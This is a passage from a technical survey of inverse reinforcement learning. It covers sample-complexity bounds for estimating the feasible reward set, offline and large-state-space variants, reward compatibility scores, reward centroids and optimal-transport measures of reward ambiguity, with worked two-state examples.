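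The first experiment uses a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that offer shortcuts. In one case, each added demonstrator knows more portals than the one before, and the last knows them all. In the other, each demonstrator knows a single portal. The comparison method, maximum-entropy IRL, fits one reward to all the demonstrations under the entropy-regularised model. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

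| Case | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Growing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second case is more informative because no demonstrator in it is ever good. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improves there, since it assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes. The paper also proves that this method and a ranking-based one can keep a fixed error however small the closeness bound is.

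In the second experiment, the demonstrations are chains of calls to five arithmetic tools, and each demonstrator uses only one tool correctly. The paper trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score responses, and measured how often it scored the correct response above one with a single error. The rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 0.323, below the 0.5 that a constant reward would give.

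The method depends on the numbers ε, which an observer may not know. In the grid experiments, ε was 0.1 for every demonstrator, however many portals it knew. If ε is too small, the set can exclude the real reward, and if it is too large, the demonstrator does not narrow the set. The paper suggests starting with a large value and lowering it while monitoring performance. The observer must then be able to run a validation test, instead of needing knowledge of the demonstrators.

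## Estimating the whole set from samples, 2021 to 2026

In 2019 and 2021, Komanduru and Honorio bounded the number of observations an algorithm needs to find one valid reward. In 2021, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues changed the goal to estimating the whole feasible reward set, from which an observer can later choose a reward by any rule.

Most of this work is on undiscounted problems that end after H steps, with rewards that can differ from step to step. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, called n and k in earlier sections.

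### The distance between two sets

In 2023, Metelli and colleagues measured the error of an estimated set by its *Hausdorff distance* from the true one. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between their corresponding entries.

Lindner and colleagues compare the two halves of such a condition to recall and precision. An estimate that contains every possible reward misses nothing, so it has perfect recall, but its precision is poor. An estimate that contains only the zero reward has perfect precision and poor recall.

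This distance is useful only if the rewards are bounded. The feasible reward set is a cone, so if one of its rewards is 0.1 away from another cone, ten times that reward is 1 away, and larger multiples are farther still, without limit. The distance between the two cones is therefore infinite. Metelli and colleagues avoid this by keeping every entry of the reward between −1 and 1. Both sets contain the zero reward, so the distance is then at most 1.

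An algorithm meets their guarantee if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its estimate is within distance ε of the true set. This also limits the return lost by using an estimated reward. If no entry of that reward is wrong by more than ε, the return of any policy is wrong by at most Hε, so a policy that is optimal for the estimated reward loses at most 2Hε under the true one.

### How estimation errors move the set

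The closed form of 2021 shows what happens when the observer knows the expert's policy but has only an estimate P̂ of the transition probabilities P:

1. Take any reward in the true set and write it as a shaping term, built from a list of values V, minus shortfalls.
2. Keep V and the shortfalls, but replace P with P̂. The result fits the estimated problem. At step h, each entry changes by at most H − h, the largest value the remaining steps can have, times the sum of the absolute errors in the probabilities. Let ρ be the largest such change.
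3. Some entries may now exceed 1 in absolute value, by at most ρ. Dividing the reward by 1 + ρ brings them back into range, and the reward still fits because the set is a cone.
4. Together, these two changes move no entry by more than 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

The same argument works from the estimated set to the true one, so the Hausdorff distance between them is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). Small errors in the transition probabilities therefore move the set only slightly. With 20 steps and a total error of 0.005 in each row of probabilities, the distance is at most 0.17.

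Errors in the policy are different, because a very small one can change the feasible set a lot. Suppose the expert faces a single choice between actions a and b. If it always takes a, the feasible set is the triangle r(a) ≥ r(b). If it takes b with probability 0.001, the two actions must be equally good, and the set is the diagonal r(a) = r(b). The reward with r(a) = 1 and r(b) = −1 is in the triangle, and the nearest point on the diagonal is (0, 0), at a distance of 1. A change of 0.001 in the policy therefore moves the set by 1, which is the farthest it can move.

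Metelli and colleagues' theorem therefore compares only which actions the true and estimated policies ever take. Lindner and colleagues' version instead multiplies the shortfall by the difference in probabilities, which would make the change gradual. The example shows that their version fails for some pairs of policies.

An observer who has watched 1,000 choices has a 37 percent chance of never having seen b, and in that case will report the triangle. The triangle contains the diagonal, so this estimate has perfect recall, but its precision is poor. The number of choices needed depends on the probability of the expert's rarest action, which the observer does not know. This problem does not arise when the expert is deterministic, because one observation in each state at each step reveals the whole policy.

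Restricting the reward can also make the set change abruptly after a small error in the estimated transition probabilities, even if the policy is known. Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state with probability 0.501 and to a bad one otherwise, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. Under a state-only reward, the good state must be worth at least as much as the bad one. If the observer estimates the probability as 0.499, the inequality reverses, and the distance between the true and estimated sets is 1. A reward that can depend on the action avoids this problem, because a small bonus for the expert's action keeps it optimal. Metelli and colleagues give similar examples for rewards that must be the same at every step and for rewards that must leave a fixed margin between the expert's action and the others.

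### The price of the whole set

Metelli and colleagues proved that any algorithm that meets the guarantee on every problem needs, on some problem, an average of at least

(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples. The theorem applies when δ is at most 1/32 and there are at least 9 states, 2 actions and 12 steps. The algorithm may sample any action in any state at any step, and it may know the expert's policy. If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, H³ becomes H² and the constant becomes 1/512.

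For a grid with 25 squares, four actions and 20 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 570,000 samples, or 285 for each combination of square, action and step. The formula's two terms come from two kinds of hard problem.

In one example, a state has A actions, and all but one lead to a good state or a bad one with equal probability. The agent then stays there. The remaining action, which the expert doesn't take, leads to the good state slightly more often. Any reward function that favours the good state must assign this action a lower reward, or the expert would take it. The observer must therefore find out which action it is. An extra probability of about ε/H is enough to matter because the agent collects the benefit for up to H steps. Detecting a bias of that size takes about (H/ε)² log(1/δ) samples for each action.

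The expert's action leads to each of about S next states with equal probability. Each of the other actions makes half of these states slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely. There are about 2^S possible patterns, and for each one some reward is high on exactly the favoured half. The observer therefore has to learn most of the pattern, which takes about S(H/ε)² samples for each action.

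Repeating these problems across all states and steps multiplies both counts by SH. The S inside the bracket appears because covering all rewards at once requires the observer to estimate the whole distribution of the next state. For a single reward fixed in advance, the observer needs only the average value of the next state, one number for each action.

A simple method called US-IRL needs a number of samples that grows at the same rate as the lower bound, up to logarithmic factors. It samples every action once in every state at every step, updates its estimates, and repeats until its confidence intervals are narrow enough. The formula that guarantees its success has much larger constants than the lower bound, and for the grid above it gives more than 10¹¹ samples, several hundred thousand times the bound.

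The bound is a worst-case result that applies to every algorithm, however it chooses its samples, but only when the goal is to estimate the whole set of valid rewards. Finding one valid reward, such as 1 for the expert's actions and 0 for all others, requires no transition data.

### Choosing where to sample

Uniform sampling takes more samples than necessary at later steps. Lindner and colleagues give a confidence width for each entry of the reward that is proportional to H − h, where H is the horizon and h is the step, because an error at an early step affects more of the steps after it. The number of samples needed for a given width therefore grows with (H − h)². With 20 steps, matching the number of samples to each step's width would take about a third as many samples as sampling every step as often as the first.

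In most environments, an observer also can't sample wherever it likes. A robot that wants to know what a door at the end of a corridor does has to walk there first. Lindner and colleagues' algorithm, AceIRL, learns by acting in the environment and seeing what the expert would do in each state it reaches. It repeats four steps:

1. Compute how uncertain the reward is for each state, action and step.
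2. Find a policy that leads to the places where the uncertainty matters most.
3. Follow this policy for a number of episodes and record the transitions and the expert's actions.
4. Update the estimates, and stop if the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

A basic version uses only the current uncertainty. The full version also predicts how much the next episodes will reduce that uncertainty and excludes policies that can no longer be optimal, but it requires solving a convex optimisation problem in each round.

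The guarantee here limits the loss in return rather than the error in each entry of the reward, so a large error in a state that the agent can hardly ever reach does little harm. Lindner and colleagues show that uniform sampling needs at most about H⁵SA/ε² samples to meet this guarantee when rewards are at most 1, and that AceIRL does as well in the worst case even though it cannot sample any state and action at will. The power of H is higher than in the 2023 bound because limiting the loss in return to ε allows an error of only about ε/H in each entry.

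The missing factor S does not contradict the lower bound because, as Metelli and colleagues explain, the earlier papers compare each set with one reference reward from the other instead of with the worst one. They also point out that AceIRL can return rewards outside any fixed range. Lindner and colleagues give a tighter bound for problems where the best policy is clearly better than the rest, and in their simulations AceIRL did significantly better than more naive exploration.

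### When the data are fixed

Often the observer has only recordings and can neither explore nor question the expert. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) assumes two sets of recordings, one of a deterministic expert and one of another policy that takes the expert's actions at least sometimes. If neither policy ever tries some action, even unlimited recordings cannot show where it leads, so they generally cannot determine the feasible reward set.

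The recordings do determine two other sets. The *sub-feasible set* contains the rewards that fit the expert no matter what the untried actions do. The *super-feasible set* contains the rewards that fit for at least one possible behaviour of those actions. The true set always lies between them, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that these are the tightest inner and outer sets such data can determine.

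Suppose the recordings from the two-state environment show only an expert that starts in state 1 and always goes to 2. The observer doesn't know where "go to 1" leads from either state. With γ = 0.9, this divides the rewards into three groups:

| Reward | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step taken from state 2, 0 otherwise | Certainly fits | No destination of "go to 1" beats state 2 |
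| The same, less 0.1 for each choice of "go to 2" | Undecided | "Go to 1" might also lead to state 2, without the cost |
| 1 for each choice of "go to 1", 0 otherwise | Certainly does not fit | The expert earns nothing, and "go to 1" earns 1 wherever it leads |

The undecided reward fits in the real environment, but the observer cannot accept it because an untried action might lead to the same place as the expert's. For the same reason, with recordings of the expert alone, no reward function in the sub-feasible set gives more reward to another action than to the expert's in any state the expert visits. So the observer can never be sure that the expert gave up an immediate reward for a later one. Lazzati and colleagues remark that this brings IRL closer to copying the expert. If the other recordings show that some action leads elsewhere, a reward function that gives more reward to that action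 can enter the sub-feasible set.

They propose two algorithms. IRLO estimates the transitions from the recordings and computes both sets as though the estimates were exact. It needs enough expert recordings to cover every state the expert visits at each step, but this number doesn't depend on ε. With finite data, its inner set may contain rewards that don't fit, and its outer set may leave out some that do.

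PIRLO corrects this by using every transition model that is statistically consistent with the data. Its inner set contains only rewards that fit under all of these models, and its outer set contains every reward that fits under at least one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true set lies between the two estimates, however little data there is. The number of recordings needed has an extra term that grows with H⁶ and is larger when some of the expert's situations are rare in the other policy's recordings.

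PIRLO allows a different transition model for each side of a comparison so that it can test any given reward in polynomial time. The relaxation makes the inner set a little smaller and the outer set a little larger. With this test, a user can check the output of another IRL algorithm and learn whether it fits, doesn't fit or remains undecided.

### Large state spaces

The 2023 lower bound grows with S², so estimating the set is impractical in an environment with millions of states. Ordinary reinforcement learning can avoid this growth in a *linear MDP*, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. The amount of data needed then depends on d instead of S.

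This assumption doesn't help with the feasible reward set. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati and colleagues show that any algorithm that estimates the set accurately may have to query the expert about S times. Their 2025 paper, *Reward Compatibility*, gives a short proof:

1. The expert makes a single decision in one of S possible states. The only feature is 1 for action a and 0 for action b, so a reward is a single number θ, paid for taking a in any state.
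2. If the expert takes a in every state, every θ from 0 to 1 fits.
3. If the expert takes a in every state but one, and b in that one, only θ = 0 fits.
4. An observer who has not asked about every state cannot tell these two experts apart, and their feasible sets differ by a fixed amount.

The linear structure constrains the environment and the reward but not the expert's policy. If the observer already knows the policy, the difficulty disappears, and there is an algorithm whose required sample size does not depend on S. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same negative result for an expert whose loss lies in a known range, so allowing for imperfect experts does not remove the problem.

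The proof also reveals an odd feature of the goal, which is that the feasible set excludes a reward however little the expert loses under it. If there are a million equally likely states and θ = 1, an expert that takes b in one of them loses one millionth of the possible reward. This reward is excluded just as θ = −1 is, although under θ = −1 the same expert makes the wrong choice in almost every state.

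### Scoring one reward at a time

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no question with a score, which they call the *(non)compatibility* of a reward r:

C(r) = (the best possible return under r) − (the expert's return under r).

The feasible reward set contains exactly the rewards with a score of zero. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake and a bowl of soup. A reward function that gives 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and −1 to the soup scores 0.01. One that gives −1 to the muffin and the cake and 1 to the soup scores 2. Neither is feasible, but the first is much closer to being feasible.

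The score has the same ambiguity as the original problem. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, although it reverses the order of the cake and the soup. The expert's choice of the muffin gives no information about that order.

An algorithm can now take a reward and a threshold Δ and report whether the reward's score is at most Δ, instead of outputting an infinite set. CATY-IRL, by Lazzati and colleagues, first explores the environment without targeting any particular reward. For each reward, it then estimates the best possible return from the exploration data and subtracts the expert's return, estimated from the demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated scores of all rewards are within ε of their true values at the same time. Setting Δ = ε then accepts every reward in the feasible set and no reward whose true score is above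 2ε.

The table gives the number of episodes that is enough, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Environment | Expert demonstrations | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Finitely many states | H³SA/ε² · log(1/δ) | H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) |
| Linear MDP with d features | H³d/ε² · log(1/δ) | H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) |

In a linear MDP, neither number depends on S. For finitely many states, Lazzati and colleagues prove a matching lower bound on exploration, and the factor S in the bracket disappears if the user wants to test only a few rewards. The formula looks like the 2023 bound, but it counts whole episodes instead of single transitions, and ε is the error in total return instead of in one entry of the reward.

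The 2025 paper extends the method to suboptimal experts, with the same amount of exploration, and to fixed recordings in environments with finitely many states. It leaves fixed recordings in linear MDPs as an open problem. The 2024 paper acknowledges that linear MDPs are a strong assumption, and it does not test the algorithm in practice.

### Fast rates for entropy-regularised experts

An entropy-regularised expert takes every action with positive probability, so rare actions no longer cause abrupt changes in the set. If the reward is also a weighted sum θ · φ of d known features, and every change in the weights changes behaviour, then only one weight vector fits the expert, and estimating the set means estimating a single point.

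In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied how quickly this estimate improves with the number n of recorded trajectories. They assume that the algorithm has access to the environment, so n counts only demonstrations. The method chooses the weights θ that minimise the difference between the best regularised return under θ and the average reward of the recorded trajectories under θ. This difference is convex in θ and depends on the data only through the trajectories' average features.

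Earlier bounds on the excess of this loss over its minimum were proportional to 1/√n. The new bound is proportional to 1/n, so halving it takes about twice as much data instead of four times as much. The error in the average features is about 1/√n, which shifts the location of the minimum by a similar distance. The loss is approximately quadratic near its minimum, so this shift raises it by only about 1/n. Most of the proof shows that the curvature doesn't change too quickly for this argument to work.

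The rate applies to two quantities. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectories and those of the learned policy, minus the smallest divergence that any weights can achieve. The second is the squared error in the weights, with each direction scaled by the curvature of the loss, so directions that hardly affect behaviour contribute little. The unsquared error therefore shrinks like 1/√n.

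A single decision between two actions shows the difference. Let λ = 1, and let the reward be a single weight θ for the first action and 0 for the second. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first action. The table assumes 10,000 observations.

| Expert's probability of the first action | True θ | Typical error in θ | Average squared error weighted by curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
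| 90% | 2.20 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |

The rate is the same for both experts, although the second weight is three times as uncertain. The observer can predict either expert's choices in this environment very well, but an error of 0.10 in the weight could matter more in an environment where the weight affects behaviour more.

The theorem requires n to be large enough, and the minimum grows as the curvature in the flattest direction shrinks. It doesn't require the expert to visit every state, and it holds even if no weights fit the expert exactly, in which case the estimate approaches the best available weights. For environments without randomness where some weights do fit exactly, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no estimator can achieve a weighted squared error below a constant times λd/n, which matches their upper bound up to logarithmic factors. With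 random transitions, the upper bound can be larger than λd/n. They expect maximum likelihood to close the gap, but its loss is then not convex in general, and they leave open whether any computationally efficient method can achieve the best rate.

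## What an algorithm adds when it picks one reward from the set, to 2026

To predict or reproduce an expert's behaviour in a new environment, a program must settle on one policy, and it usually does so by choosing one reward from the feasible set. The policy can depend completely on that choice.

### Opposite policies from the same behaviour

Suppose the expert in the two-state environment starts in state 1 and always chooses "go to 2". Two of the rewards that fit this behavior are the *place reward* (0, 0, 1, 1), which gives 1 for each step taken from state 2, and the *action reward* (0, 1, 0, 1), which gives 1 for each choice of "go to 2".

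Now suppose the two actions swap effects, so that "go to 1" leads to state 2 and "go to 2" leads to state 1. The table gives the returns from state 1 after the swap, with γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Where the agent goes | Return under the place reward | Return under the action reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose "go to 1" | To state 2, and stays | 9 | 0 |
| Always choose "go to 2" | Stays in state 1 | 0 | 10 |
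| Choose "go to 1" in state 1 and "go to 2" in state 2 | Back and forth | 4.74 | 4.74 |

The best policy under each reward earns zero reward under the other. Let U be the discounted number of times that a policy chooses "go to 2". The policy loses 10 − U under the action reward. It loses 0.9U under the place reward, because each choice of "go to 2" puts the agent in state 1 on the next step. Every policy therefore loses at least about 4.74 under one of the two rewards.

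### Any reward, the worst reward or the average

Data from other environments could narrow the choice, under the transferability conditions described earlier. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli consider an observer without such data and sort the available methods into three groups.

Best-case methods take any reward in the set and plan with it. They need only one run of an IRL algorithm and one of a planning algorithm. They work if the chosen reward happens to lead to the same policy as the expert's own reward. Lazzati and Metelli cite several experiments in which such methods often failed in new environments. They put rules that maximise a margin, such as the linear program of 2000, in a closely related group of heuristics. The L1 support vector machine of 2019 also belongs in that group.

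**Worst-case methods** choose the policy whose largest loss over all rewards in the set is smallest. They don't need to assume that some rewards are more likely than others, but they do need a limit on the size of the reward. If we multiply the place reward and the action reward by c, both still fit the expert, and every policy loses at least 4.74c under one of them. Without a limit on c, every policy's worst-case loss is infinite, so the criterion cannot rank the policies.

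Lazzati and Metelli proposed this criterion in an earlier paper, also from 2025, and restricted each entry of the reward to lie between −1 and 1. For an optimal expert, the size of this box doesn't matter, because doubling it doubles every loss and leaves the best policy unchanged. But its shape can matter, and the expert's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the box over, for example, a limit on the sum of the absolute values.

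The criterion is also hard to compute in general, because finding the worst reward for a policy means maximising a convex function, which can have many local maxima. The resulting policy can also be very cautious. If the place reward and the action reward were the only candidates, it would choose "go to 2" slightly more than half the time and lose 4.74 whichever reward was right.

**Average case.** These methods give each reward a weight and choose the policy with the smallest weighted average loss. This turns out to be equivalent to planning with a single reward:

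1. A policy's loss under a reward is the best possible return minus the policy's return. Its average loss is therefore the average best return minus its own average return.
2. The average best return is the same whichever policy we choose, so minimising the average loss means maximising the average return.
3. Return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return is proportional to its return under the average reward.

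The average reward is called the *centroid*. The "average policy" is a policy that is optimal for the centroid, not a blend of the policies that the different rewards would produce. The argument still holds if the new environment limits how much of some cost the agent can incur, because the limit only shrinks the set of allowed policies.

The feasible reward set is convex, so its centroid is also a reward that fits the expert. An average-case method therefore also picks one reward from the set, but by a stated rule. The rule depends on how the rewards are weighted, and the weights can't be equal over the whole cone because its volume is infinite.

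### How the cones divide a box

A common solution, dating back to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL of 2007, gives equal weight to every reward in the box and none to the rest. This weighting favors some policies over others, because their cones take up unequal volumes of the box.

The problem is clearest with state-only rewards, which form a square in the two-state environment, with R(1) and R(2) each between −1 and 1. "Always go to 2" and "always go to 1" each fit the rewards in one half of the square, on opposite sides of the diagonal R(1) = R(2). "Alternate" and "stay put" fit only the constant rewards on the diagonal, which has no area, so a uniform prior over the square gives these two policies zero probability.

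If rewards can depend on the action, each of the four policies has a share of the box, but the shares are unequal. The table gives their volumes for γ = 0.9, calculated exactly and then rounded to whole percentages.

| Policy | Share of the state-only square | Share of the state-action box |
|---|---|---|
| Always go to 1 | 50% | 34% |
| Always go to 2 | 50% | 34% |
| Alternate | 0% | 29% |
| Stay put | 0% | 3% |

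Lazzati and Metelli prove the point with a different environment. An agent can stay in state 1 or move permanently to state 2, which has two actions that both stay there. When γ is close to 1, staying in state 1 is optimal only if it gives more reward than either action in state 2, which is true for a third of the rewards in the box. Each of the two policies that stay in state 1 is therefore optimal for a sixth of the box, a volume of 8/3 out of 16, instead of a quarter.

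The same bias affects entropy-regularised experts. In an environment with one state and two actions, the rewards that fit an expert with λ = 1 form a line. The part of this line inside the box, measured along one axis, has length 2 if the expert takes both actions equally often, and 2 − log 2 ≈ 1.31 if it takes one of them a third of the time.

For optimal experts, the bias depends on the particular environment. If the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the box gives every deterministic policy the same volume on average, because swapping the transitions of two actions swaps the roles of the policies that use them. For entropy-regularised and Boltzmann experts, the bias can remain even after this averaging.

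It is less clear how much this bias harms an observer who has already seen the expert's policy. If an optimal expert visits every state, all the rewards that fit lie in a single cone, and the volumes of the other cones are irrelevant. If we kept the box but divided each reward's weight by the volume of its cone, every policy would have an equal share of the weight, but each cone's centroid, and so every prediction, would stay the same. In this case, the predictions depend on how the weight is spread within the cone.

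The cones' shares of the volume matter when the expert leaves some states unvisited. The feasible set then combines the cones of all policies that agree with the expert in the states it visited, and a cone with a larger volume shifts the centroid further towards itself.

### The corrected prior and its centroid

To give every policy an equal share, Lazzati and Metelli limit the value function V and the shortfalls A in the 2021 formula instead of the reward itself.

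For an optimal expert with policy π, each V(s) ranges from −C₁k_π to C₁k_π, and the shortfall A(s, a) of each unused action ranges from 0 to C₂. C₁ and C₂ are the same for all policies, and k_π is a correction for each policy. Every reward within these limits gets equal weight, and if the constants are large enough, these rewards include the whole box.

The correction is needed because converting V and A into a reward changes volumes by the factor |det(I − γP)|, where P is the transition matrix under π. In the two-state environment, this factor is 0.1 for "always go to 1" and "always go to 2", 0.19 for "alternate" and 0.01 for "stay put". Setting k_π to |det(I − γP)|^(−1/n), where n is the number of states, cancels this factor. With k actions, each deterministic policy then has a volume of 2ⁿC₁ⁿC₂^(n(k−1)).

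This choice also makes the centroid easy to find, because the range of V(s) is symmetric about zero, so V and the shaping terms average to zero. The shortfall of each unused action averages C₂/2. The centroid therefore assigns a reward of 0 to the expert's actions and −C₂/2 to all others. Adding a constant and rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0.

For the entropy-regularised and Boltzmann models, the policy determines the shortfalls and only V is free, so averaging removes the shaping and leaves a function of the policy. In the last column of the table, the optimal expert follows "always go to 2". The expert for the other two models goes to state 2 nine times out of ten from state 1 and chooses evenly in state 2.

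| Model of the expert | Centroid after rescaling | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for others | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Entropy-regularised | log π(a \| s) | (−2.30, −0.11, −0.69, −0.69) |
| Boltzmann | log of π(a \| s) divided by the largest probability in s | (−2.20, 0, 0, 0) |

These formulas assume that the expert visits every state. If an optimal expert never visits a state, the centroid gives 1/k to each of that state's k actions. This follows from the equal shares, since each action is chosen in 1/k of the ways to complete the expert's policy. For example, an expert that starts in state 1 and stays there has the centroid (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5).

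None of these formulas contain the transition probabilities or the discount factor. For the optimal expert, the centroid is a case of the simple recipe that Cao and colleagues mention. Shaping represents any value the expert might place on particular states. The prior gives equal probability to each such preference and its opposite, so they cancel and leave only a preference for the actions themselves. In the original environment, planning with the centroid still gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's real reward, if the model of behaviour is right.

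In a new environment the prior can decide the outcome. With the "always go to 2" expert, the three priors lead to three different policies in the swapped environment:

| Equal weights on | Centroid | Best policy from state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The state-only square | (−0.33, −0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | Move to state 2 and stay |
| The state-action box | (−0.27, −0.09, −0.13, 0.53) | Go back and forth |
| The corrected set | (0, 1, 0, 1) | Stay in state 1 |

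Equal shares do not make the corrected prior's answer more likely to be right. An expert that wanted to be in state 2 would lose its entire return of 9 under the corrected prior's policy. Lazzati and Metelli describe the prior as a mathematical tool and do not claim that the expert's reward is drawn from it. Any other reading would be strange, because the prior changes with the environment in which the observer watched the expert, and the expert's preferences need not change with it.

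The shares are also equal only in that environment. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which two actions both keep the agent in state 1, and then one of them is changed to lead to state 2. The prior corrected for the old environment gives the two policies unequal volumes in the new one. It includes many rewards under which staying is worse than leaving, so the policy that leaves gets the larger share.

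The centroid for the entropy-regularised expert is log π, a reward that was already known. Fu, Luo and Levine discussed it in their work on transferable rewards and found it promising for imitation but prone to errors in new environments, so they added assumptions that shrink the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli instead defend log π as the reward with the smallest average error for an observer who cannot justify any such assumption.

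### Estimating the centroid

Because the centroid does not depend on the transitions, recordings of the expert are enough to estimate it. For a deterministic expert, the observer only needs to see each visited state once. If each of the m visited states appears in a recording with probability at least p, and each recording has at least as many steps as there are states, then log(m/δ)/p recordings are enough to recover the centroid exactly with probability at least 1 − δ. For 25 visited states, p = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 63 recordings are enough.

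The other two models need far more data because the observer must estimate probabilities and then take their logarithms, which magnifies errors for rare actions. For an entropy-regularised expert with n states and k actions, the guarantee requires

16 log²(4nk/δ)/(p ε² π_min)

recordings to bring every entry of the centroid within ε, where π_min is a lower limit on the probability of the expert's rarest action. With 25 states, four actions, ε = 0.1, π_min = 0.05 and the same p and δ, this is about 26 million. The formula for the Boltzmann model has 33 in place of 16 and a slightly larger logarithm.

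An error of ε in the reward changes the best possible return in a new environment by at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The error here is the difference between the estimated centroid and the exact one, so the bound does not limit the distance between the centroid and the expert's real reward.

Lazzati and Metelli also ran simulations on a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, four to move and one to stay. In the new environment, each movement action took the agent in the opposite direction, much like the swap in the two-state example. Some simulations put certain squares off limits. In the simplest case, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped.

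They gave the method the expert's exact policy and compared its output with a "mimic" policy, whose occupancy measure in the new environment is as close as possible to the expert's in the old one. The two were similar because both repeated the expert's actions as far as they could. The main difference was that the mimic gave more weight to states the expert visited often and early, while the centroid treated all visited states alike. Results were similar for experts with random behaviour.

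These simulations confirm that planning with the centroid is a kind of imitation. They don't test whether it achieves what the expert wanted, because they compare it with the mimic, not with a known reward. The method is also limited to small, finite environments. Lazzati and Metelli leave larger environments, and where the method works well, to future work.

### Keeping constant rewards out

A program can also fail by picking a useless reward. A constant reward is always feasible, so a linear program that imposes only the feasibility constraints may return one, depending on how the solver breaks ties. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proposes three remedies, which can be combined.

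The program can penalize unseen actions by requiring a positive shortfall for every state-action pair that no demonstrator visited. The constant reward gives every action a shortfall of zero, so it violates this requirement whenever some pair is unvisited. The effect is similar to choosing a reward from the interior of the feasible set, where the centroid usually lies. The penalty assumes that unseen actions are suboptimal. If every demonstrator overlooked the best action in some state, that action's shortfall under the real reward is zero, and the penalty pushes the program away from that reward.

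If the observer knows that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given amount, the program can add this as a linear constraint. Every policy has the same return under a constant reward, so requiring any positive difference excludes that reward. Because rewards in this paper must sum to 1, the constraint also excludes rewards that are nearly constant.

The program can use the selection rule from the paper's experiments. It picks the reward that gives the average demonstrator the largest lead over a baseline policy known to be bad. If no natural baseline is available, the paper suggests a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random.

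In the two-state example, suppose the only demonstrator is optimal and always goes to state 2, the baseline is random, and both starting states are equally likely. The demonstrator's occupancy measure minus the baseline's is (−0.25, −0.20, −0.25, 0.70), so the reward with the largest difference in return is (0, 0, 0, 1), which is nonzero only for staying in state 2. This reward fits the demonstrator and separates it clearly from the baseline, but it is zero for moving from state 1 to state 2, which the demonstrator also does.

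This method typically gives sparse answers like these, because a linear program generally has a solution at a corner of the region it searches, whereas a centroid averages over the interior. In the swapped environment, the reward (0, 0, 0, 1) makes going back and forth the best policy. More than one reward may reach the maximum, so the solver may have to break ties.

### Measuring ambiguity by optimal transport

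Another proposal is to measure how far apart the candidate rewards are before choosing a central one. Baheri (2023), in *Understanding Reward Ambiguity Through Optimal Transport Theory in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability. A *ground metric* sets the effort of moving a unit of probability between any two points.

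Baheri maps each reward in the feasible set to a point in a space with this distance and uses the distances between the points to measure ambiguity. Baheri's centroid is the reward with the smallest total distance to the others. It resembles a median more than an average, so it generally differs from the centroid of Lazzati and Metelli.

The paper states four theorems, and at least two of them have serious problems:

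- *Convergence.* As demonstrations accumulate, the inferred reward supposedly approaches the true one. This cannot hold in general, because the place reward and the action reward can produce the same data. The proof shows that some subsequence of the inferred rewards converges, then assumes that its limit is the true reward.
- *A unique centroid.* A centroid exists if the space of rewards is closed and bounded. Baheri adds that it is unique if the ground metric is strictly convex, as ordinary straight-line distance is meant to be. But with only two candidate rewards, every point on the straight line between them has the same total distance to both.
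- *Robustness.* Noise in the demonstrations moves the inferred reward by at most some constant that depends on the noise. In a bounded space this is true of any method, because no two rewards can be further apart than the width of the space. The theorem does not show that the constant shrinks as the noise does.
- *Dimension.* The average distance between candidates grows with the number of state-action pairs, which Baheri interprets as greater ambiguity.

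Baheri reports no experiments and calls for empirical tests.

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*. The measured ambiguity depends on how one represents rewards as points and on the ground metric. Shaping a reward changes the distances unless the representation is designed to ignore shaping.

The two-state environment shows both effects. The rewards (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0.9, 0, 0.9) differ only by shaping, so they rank all policies identically there. They can be represented as distributions over state-action pairs by dividing each by its sum, which gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5). If any two different pairs are 1 apart, the transport distance between the distributions is 0.5. If a change of state adds 1 and a change of action adds another 1, the distance is 1. Both distances are positive,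 although the two rewards lead to the same behaviour in this environment.

Removing shaping and scale before measuring, as Skalse and Abate do with their distance, makes the distance between these two rewards zero. This is correct for predicting behaviour in the original environment. In the swapped environment, however, the two rewards lead to opposite policies, so a measure that ignores shaping would miss this ambiguity.
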